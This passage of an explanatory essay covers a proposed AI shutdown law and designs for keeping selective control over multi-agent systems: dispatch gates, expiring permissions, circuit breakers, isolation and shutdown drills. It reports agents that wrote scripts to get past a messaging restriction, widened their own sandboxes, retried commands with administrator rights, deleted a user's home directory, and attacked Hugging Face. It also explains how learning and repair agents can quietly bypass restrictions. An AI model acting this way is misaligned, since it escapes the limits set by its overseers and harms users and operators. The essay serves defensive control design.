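One supporter, in a statement published by Ted Lieu's office, points out that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Financial incentives strengthen the supporters' argument. A provider that withdraws a model loses revenue and angers its customers, while much of the harm from leaving it running may fall on strangers. Suppose stopping would cost the provider £1 million and prevent £10 million of harm, of which the provider would have to pay only £500,000. The provider then has no financial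 reason to stop, even if it is certain of the danger. An outside authority can take the other £9.5 million into account.

Critics doubt that the authority would use the power well. *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (Reason, 2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who thinks the government is very unlikely to act quickly enough to solve a cyber intrusion. He also warns that companies may do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. The 30-day allowance for defects lends some support to that warning. Regular independent tests of the switch, which California is considering, would be one answer to it.

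The most common complaint about a shutdown is that it would disable too much. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The Kill Switch Act would place that duty on the model's provider instead, but the doctors would still lose their software if it depended on the model. Feldgoise and colleagues, who take no side on a mandate, explain that narrow and broad switches exist at every level. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or all of them. They think narrow measures could deal with a malicious customer, but an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad ones and more coordination. A law that asks only for a full shutdown gives companies little reason to build the narrower switches that could suffice in some emergencies.

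An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that foreign governments will not want American agents if Washington can have them switched off. The June withdrawal had already shown those governments that Washington can do this. According to Small Wars Journal, Rozenshtein's criticism is that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent legal framework for using it. On this view, the Kill Switch Act would add conditions, notice and appeals to one use of a power the government already has in another form. But the Act would not necessarily replace the older power, so an official who found the new procedure inconvenient might still turn to export controls.

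Marlin, a commentator quoted in Computer Weekly, raises technical objections: stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done, no US order can reach copies of a model that run abroad, and a shutdown button would be a target for anyone who wants to steal it or forge an order. The first two objections are correct and show that the switch is insufficient, but it could still be useful, since OpenAI could, on its own authority, have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The third is weaker because providers can already switch off their own servers and, according to Anadolu Agency, the bill would give DHS no direct access to them. A forger would have to convince the company that the order was real.

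Marlin's remaining objection, that nobody can shut down what they never saw, is the hardest to answer with a shutdown law. During the July attack, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew whose agents were responsible. If the Kill Switch Act had been in force, DHS would have had the authority to order a shutdown but no way of knowing which company to send the order to.

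## Designing for selective and lasting intervention

A company may have the authority, the switch and the readiness to stop a system today, but find in six months that the switch no longer has the same effect. Agents learn, keep copies of one another's work, pass on permissions and repair faults, and any of these can open a new route to an effect that people thought they could block. In *From Emergence to Reversibility*, Han and Boyle (2026) ask how such a system can keep improving while an authorised person can still stop one specified effect, and keep it stopped, without interrupting the rest of the service.

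### How a working restriction loses its effect

The paper's example is a logistics system with four kinds of agent. Planners issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send vehicles along them, and repair agents keep the communication links working. At first, every dispatch needs a new route, so a supervisor can close a region, for example during a flood, by withholding routes into it while deliveries elsewhere continue.

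As the agents get better at their jobs, checkers start saving verified routes as reusable plans, and repair agents learn to restore failed relays, which carry messages between agents. Deliveries speed up and still comply with every rule. But the next time the supervisor closes a region, vehicles keep entering it. This happens because a checker sends an old plan through a repaired relay to a dispatcher, and the system treats any verified plan as valid. No agent has exceeded its role. The supervisor can still withhold routes, but dispatchers can now use saved plans instead.

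A gate on dispatch would still work. The interface that sends vehicles would accept only requests with a current authorisation for the region, so the checkers could keep their old plans but couldn't move a vehicle. Han and Boyle distinguish what creates a capability (here, fresh routes), what sustains it (stored plans and repaired relays) and what permits its effects (the authority to dispatch). Better planning can make fresh routes unnecessary, but it doesn't give an agent the authority to dispatch.

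The gate is easy to add once somebody knows about the bypass. Discovering the bypass beforehand is harder, because systems with and without the gate score the same on the usual measures of speed and compliance until someone tries to close a region.

Learning also undermines the assumption in Ramadge and Wonham's theory that a supervisor enforces a rule within a fixed set L of possible event sequences. When agents learn, they add sequences to L, so a controllable rule may become uncontrollable even if the supervisor has not changed.

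### A test for remaining control

Han and Boyle turn the idea into a test with two limits. The highest acceptable risk is ε, and the lowest acceptable level of service is u. Let h be the system's history and current state, and J any intervention that the supervisor has the authority to make. The interventions that still give selective control are

F(h) = { J : Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u }

Risk(J) is the worst-case probability that the forbidden effect still occurs within a fixed period, given a declared list of ways agents might adapt, repair links or work together. Service(J) is the amount of useful work that continues. The system passes if F(h) contains at least one intervention after every change, though the intervention can differ each time.

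Suppose the logistics company sets ε at 1% and u at 80% of normal deliveries to other regions. With invented figures, its options might look like this:

| Intervention | Risk before learning | Risk after learning | Service | In F(h) after learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold routes | 0.5% | 60% | 95% | No |
| Gate on dispatch | 0.5% | 0.5% | 90% | Yes |
| Shut everything down | 0% | 0% | 0% | No |

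Without the gate, F(h) would be empty after learning. The company would have to choose between a closure that usually fails and a shutdown that stops every delivery.

The result depends heavily on the declared list of adaptations. An analyst who applied this test when OpenAI rebuilt its package store in July 2026 could still have calculated a low risk, unless the list included agents using the permissions they needed for installing software to leave notes.

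Han and Boyle call an intervention effective if it passes the test for the system's actual history, and justified if it passes for every history that fits the records. If nobody recorded that a dispatcher had passed its authority to another agent, the gate might still work, but the supervisor could not show that it did. The supervisor could then add monitoring, make a narrower claim or fall back on a restriction that has better evidence behind it. The agents' own reports about who holds authority are not enough, because those agents are the ones being restricted.

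Han and Boyle present a research agenda and report no experiments. They propose copying a group of agents at one point in its history, letting the copies remember and delegate different things, and then giving every copy the same order to restrict an effect. Until someone runs such a study, nobody will know how often ordinary learning defeats a restriction, or whether a simple fixed gate would work as well as the more elaborate procedures they suggest.

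### Replacing a control before it fails

One of those procedures is a control handoff, which moves the point of intervention to a new mechanism before the old one stops working. Before retiring the old mechanism, the company tests that the new one blocks the forbidden effect while service continues, gives the supervisor the right to use it, and carries over any restriction already in force. Carrying over restrictions is easy to forget. If a region is closed when the company switches to the dispatch gate, and the gate starts with every region open, vehicles will enter the closed region.

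To tell when a handoff is due, the company needs to know what each control depends on. Han and Boyle propose writing this down in a revocability record. Anyone who wants to update the system then has to state which claims of control the update preserves, replaces or leaves unjustified.

The shop could add a gate of its own, a program that checks just before each delivery from the queue whether staff have flagged the claim. Its revocability record might look like this:

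| Entry | The shop's gate |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Staff flag a claim, and the gate refuses its refund order |
| Effects it blocks | Delivery of any refund order for that claim |
| Adaptations it assumes | Agents or the nightly job may queue the order again, but they have no other route to the payment service |
| Evidence | A trial with dummy claims at every stage before delivery |
| Service it must preserve | Refunds for all other claims |
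| Events that trigger a recheck | A second payment key, a new payment company or a new tool for any agent |

### Separate rights to restrict and restore

Han and Boyle also suggest, as a starting point for debate, that the right to restrict a system should be separate from the right to restore it. Certain narrow restrictions would take effect at once, with a review afterwards. Restoring service would require new evidence and independent approval. In the shop, any customer-service employee might flag a claim, but only a finance manager could clear it.

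This makes sense when a restriction does little harm, since weak evidence can then justify it. But if clearing a claim takes two weeks, each false alarm makes an honest customer wait that long, and employees who know this may hesitate to flag anything. The arrangement therefore needs someone who can review restrictions promptly.

A system should also restore only part of its earlier state when service resumes. When a region reopens, the logistics system can reuse its knowledge of the roads but should reject approvals from before the closure. The same rule would have helped the shop after its 14:00 emergency, when the queue ended up with 96 orders for 48 refunds. If the queue had rejected every order written before the new payment key, the nightly job would later have added each missing refund once.

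Some updates unintentionally weaken a control. Allowing dispatchers to delegate their authority, for example, might speed up deliveries but also let a delegate bypass the gate. The people who gain from faster deliveries may not be those who bear the risk, so Han and Boyle want someone to be explicitly responsible for such decisions and for the choice of ε and u. They leave open how this could work across several companies, where no administrator controls every route.

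### Safe systems with unsafe agents

The dispatch gate works even if every agent would send a vehicle into a closed region. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) defends this approach by comparing AI agents with people in dangerous workplaces. After an accident, managers who take the "person approach" blame an individual and respond with training or discipline. Those who take the "system approach" assume people will keep making mistakes and redesign the work so that mistakes do less harm.

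Training a model to behave better is the person approach applied to AI. Bellay and colleagues want to keep this training but add limits where the agent interacts with the rest of the system, such as a restricted language for its requests and APIs that check whether a request is reasonable. They point out that an agent may reject a forbidden action at first but, after rephrasing it several times, no longer recognise it as forbidden.

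Their paper offers arguments and examples rather than measurements, but reports from practice support it. An engineer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way past a restriction on broadcasting messages. Another engineer described an agent that started several thousand subagents, which ran out of room for their instructions, forgot them and deleted a user's home directory. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026), a study of agents on shared scientific computers, reports that some agents retried commands with administrator rights or widened their own sandboxes. These accounts don't show how common such behaviour is. Both works recommend enforcing important limits in the system beneath the agent, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), which analysed eleven real attacks,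 reaches a similar conclusion.

Agents that are safe alone can also form an unsafe system, which is the converse of Bellay and colleagues' argument. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves this with two families of numbered agents, α and β. An α agent never runs a program, and a β agent does nothing dangerous alone. Together, an α agent and a β agent run a dangerous program exactly when their numbers match.

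A company therefore cannot draw up a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe if and only if both agents are on it. Since α₁ and β₂ are safe together, both would have to be on the list, and so would α₂ and β₁ for the same reason. But then the list would also permit α₁ with β₁, which is unsafe. The company could still use a stricter list, such as one that admits only agents without tools, but it would have to give up some safe combinations.

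### A gate that every effect must pass

Brooker (2026) observes in *Agent Safety is a Box* that agents typically achieve their goals through side effects. A gate on those effects can therefore control an agent even if nobody understands its reasoning. But the gate fails if the agent can bypass it, for example by using an unrecorded second payment key.

A gate can also be in the wrong place. The gate at the shop's queue checks an order at 15:10, but the money moves on Wednesday, so it can't stop a fraud that staff discover on Tuesday. A better place would be at the payment company, just before settlement, if that company agreed to check the flag again.

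A gate that checks each request separately can miss a total that should not be allowed. If the limit is £100 per refund, an agent can pay out £600 on one claim in ten refunds of £60, unless the gate adds them up. A gate also shouldn't rely on a tool's name, which may not match what the tool does. Bellay and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an API labelled "deliver pizza" that fires a cannon.

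### Permissions that expire

An expiring permission ends unless a supervisor renews it, so the supervisor can stop the agent by doing nothing, instead of having to act as usual. This works even if a stop command cannot reach the agent, as long as the service that receives the agent's requests checks the expiry time.

Suppose a permission lasts ten minutes and the agent makes 50 calls a minute. If the supervisor decides to stop renewing it just after a renewal, the agent can still make

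10 × 50 = 500 calls

If the decision comes at a random moment between renewals, the average is 250 calls. A one-minute permission would reduce the maximum to 50 but require ten times as many renewals. Alternatively, the supervisor could keep the ten-minute permission but limit it to 100 calls, so a busy agent would have to renew every two minutes.

Delegation can let agents keep working past the time limit. If an agent can give a subagent a new ten-minute permission just before its own expires, and the subagent can do the same, a chain of three agents can work for 30 minutes and make 1,500 calls, and a longer chain might never stop. Tsipursky therefore recommends in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* that every delegated task inherit the limits of the original permission.

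Expiring permissions can also stop a system by accident. If the renewal service fails for more than ten minutes, every agent loses its permission, and when the service returns, all the agents request new ones at once. A similar rush prolonged the AWS outage of October 2025, after the leases on many servers had expired. Spreading renewals over random times reduces the rush. Expiry also doesn't stop residual activity, such as an order that another service has already accepted.

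### Circuit breakers

A software circuit breaker counts failed calls to a service and, above a threshold, refuses further calls for a set time. It then lets a few through as a test and resumes normal operation if they succeed. Engineers use it to keep one failing service from causing others to fail.

A circuit breaker can also count effects, such as refunds. If the shop normally pays 300 refunds a day, or about 12 an hour, a breaker could halt payments when more than 30 go out in an hour. Like the five-second pause on the futures exchange in 2010, it would act before anybody understood the cause.

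The breaker would miss slow misuse. An extra 15 fraudulent refunds an hour would bring the total to about 27, below the threshold, and cost the shop £21,600 a day at £60 each. The breaker also has to count refunds across all agents. If each of twenty payments agents had its own limit of 30, together they could pay 600 refunds an hour without tripping any breaker.

A circuit breaker's automatic restart is useful after an outage but dangerous after a fraud, because the breaker tests whether calls succeed, and fraudulent refunds pass that test as legitimate ones do. A breaker that guards against harmful effects should therefore stay tripped until an authorised person resets it.

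### Isolation between groups

Dividing agents into groups that cannot communicate limits how far a problem can spread. For example, splitting 1,200 agents into twelve isolated groups of 100 leaves 59,400 pairs that can exchange messages, about 8% of the number when all the agents share a folder.

Isolation also makes selective stops easier. If the groups share the work equally and u is 80%, staff can shut down two of the twelve and keep 83% of the service. Shutting down a third would leave 75%, which is below the limit.

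The separation fails if the groups share a place to leave messages, such as OpenAI's package store. Credentials can also pass between groups. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* describes how agents print commands, read logs and copy the results, which can spread a secret into files that other users see. Groups that run on the same model may also share a fault. Even perfect isolation has drawbacks, because an overloaded group cannot use an idle group's capacity, and agents cannot pass on useful discoveries to other groups.

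### Cancellation and compensation paths

Some effects will get past every gate, and Columbia Engineering's *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* warns that people may take hours or days to notice a mistake. Designers can make more of these effects reversible by giving staff longer to cancel them. If the shop's queue held orders for two hours instead of six minutes, staff could still cancel about 25 refunds, worth £1,500, at any given moment. Every honest customer would face a two-hour delay, but that hardly matters for a refund that takes until Wednesday anyway.

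A cancellation command works only if it reaches the component that now holds the work. Because compensation fails if nobody has prepared a remedy, the gate could refuse any type of action that lacks a tested compensating step, unless a person approves it.

An emergency stop may also disable the means of undoing the harm. If staff cancel the shop's only payment key, they block new refunds but can no longer recall the old ones through the payment company's API. The recall program should therefore have a separate key that can cancel refunds but not create them.

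### When repairs undo a restriction

Fault tolerance, the ability to keep working when parts fail, conflicts with restriction. A restriction has to hold on every route, because a fault-tolerant system can keep working through any route left open. For example, if a supervisor cuts a relay to stop dispatches, a repair agent may mistake the cut for a fault and build another link.

Suppose each relay in the logistics system works 95% of the time, and the supervisor has a 95% chance of successfully cutting any working relay, with all of these events independent. Replacing one relay with three reduces the chance that all are down by accident from 5% to

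0.05³ = 1 in 8,000

But if all three are working, the chance that at least one stays open after the supervisor tries to cut them is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

With a single relay, it would be 5%. If a repair agent replaces every relay that goes down, the restriction eventually fails no matter how well the supervisor cuts the relays.

A gate beyond all the relays avoids this problem because the supervisor has to apply only one restriction. However, the gate is a single point of failure for deliveries. Running several copies makes deliveries more reliable, but the supervisor must then make sure that every closure reaches every copy. Expiring authorisations help. If they last ten minutes and only the supervisor can renew them, a copy that loses contact with the supervisor will stop accepting dispatches within ten minutes.

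Han and Boyle suggest that repair agents should propose repairs, and a supervisory process that the agents cannot modify should decide which to carry out. This process would approve a repair only if the restrictions stayed in force and the service remained adequate. Similarly, before the shop's nightly job puts a missing refund back in the queue, it should check whether the refund is missing because of a fault or because someone stopped it.

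### Official advice from August 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends several of these measures in interim advice published on 20 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice followed several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions, and formal guidance will eventually replace it.

Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that organisations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs. They should write down the "red lines" it must not cross, name the people responsible for it, and not rely on instructions or the model's built-in safeguards alone. Every agent should run in a sandbox that blocks network connections by default. A proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the network, can hold unusual connections until a person approves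 them. It can also add credentials to the agent's requests so that the agent never sees the credentials.

The NCSC grades network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to no outside connection, where the agent uses a model on local hardware. It also suggests running experiments in office hours before allowing agents to work at night or at weekends, when fewer people are watching.

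If something goes wrong, the organisation should be able to shut the agent down immediately. This may require more than ending the agent's process. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer at the NCSC, has said that detecting an incident after it happens will not be enough.

The NCSC also wants outsiders to be able to tell who runs an agent, for example from publicly listed network addresses. This could have helped in July, when Hugging Face did not know who was attacking it. But OpenAI's agents worked partly through a sandbox that belonged to another company's customer, so an address might have pointed to the wrong organisation.

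The Australian Signals Directorate's earlier guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), also advises organisations to consider the simpler option of doing a repetitive task without an agent, or dropping the task. The NCSC co-wrote this guidance with agencies from four other countries.

### Stand-down drills for whole teams

An organisation can test its controls by using them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill, in which the organisation orders agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and stopped all activity. It argues that agents should get no system access until they pass, and that the drill must involve agents working as a team.

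Tsipursky describes a procedure for a broadband company. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a message to a supplier and a queued update. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission. Staff then check independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded what happened, and they do not accept a green light on a dashboard as proof.

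The shop could run such a drill by placing dummy claims at every stage, from approval to the payment company's test service, and ordering a stop at 14:00. Staff would have to keep watching until after 02:00 to observe the nightly job. The drill should also include some honest claims that the stop is supposed to leave alone. It would then measure both quantities in Han and Boyle's test, the risk that a forbidden refund gets through and the amount of service that remains.

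Drills are better at finding broken controls than at proving that failures are rare. After 30 successful drills, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%. The results also apply only to the system as it was then, so the shop should repeat the drills after any event on the recheck list in its revocability record.

A drill can itself cause damage, since a sudden stop may overload other components. The shop could start with one isolated group at a quiet time and work up to the whole system, and it would also need the payment company to take part. For services that cross company boundaries, Tsipursky recommends an outside evaluator who can check that access has ended, even when the supplier reports that the service is healthy.
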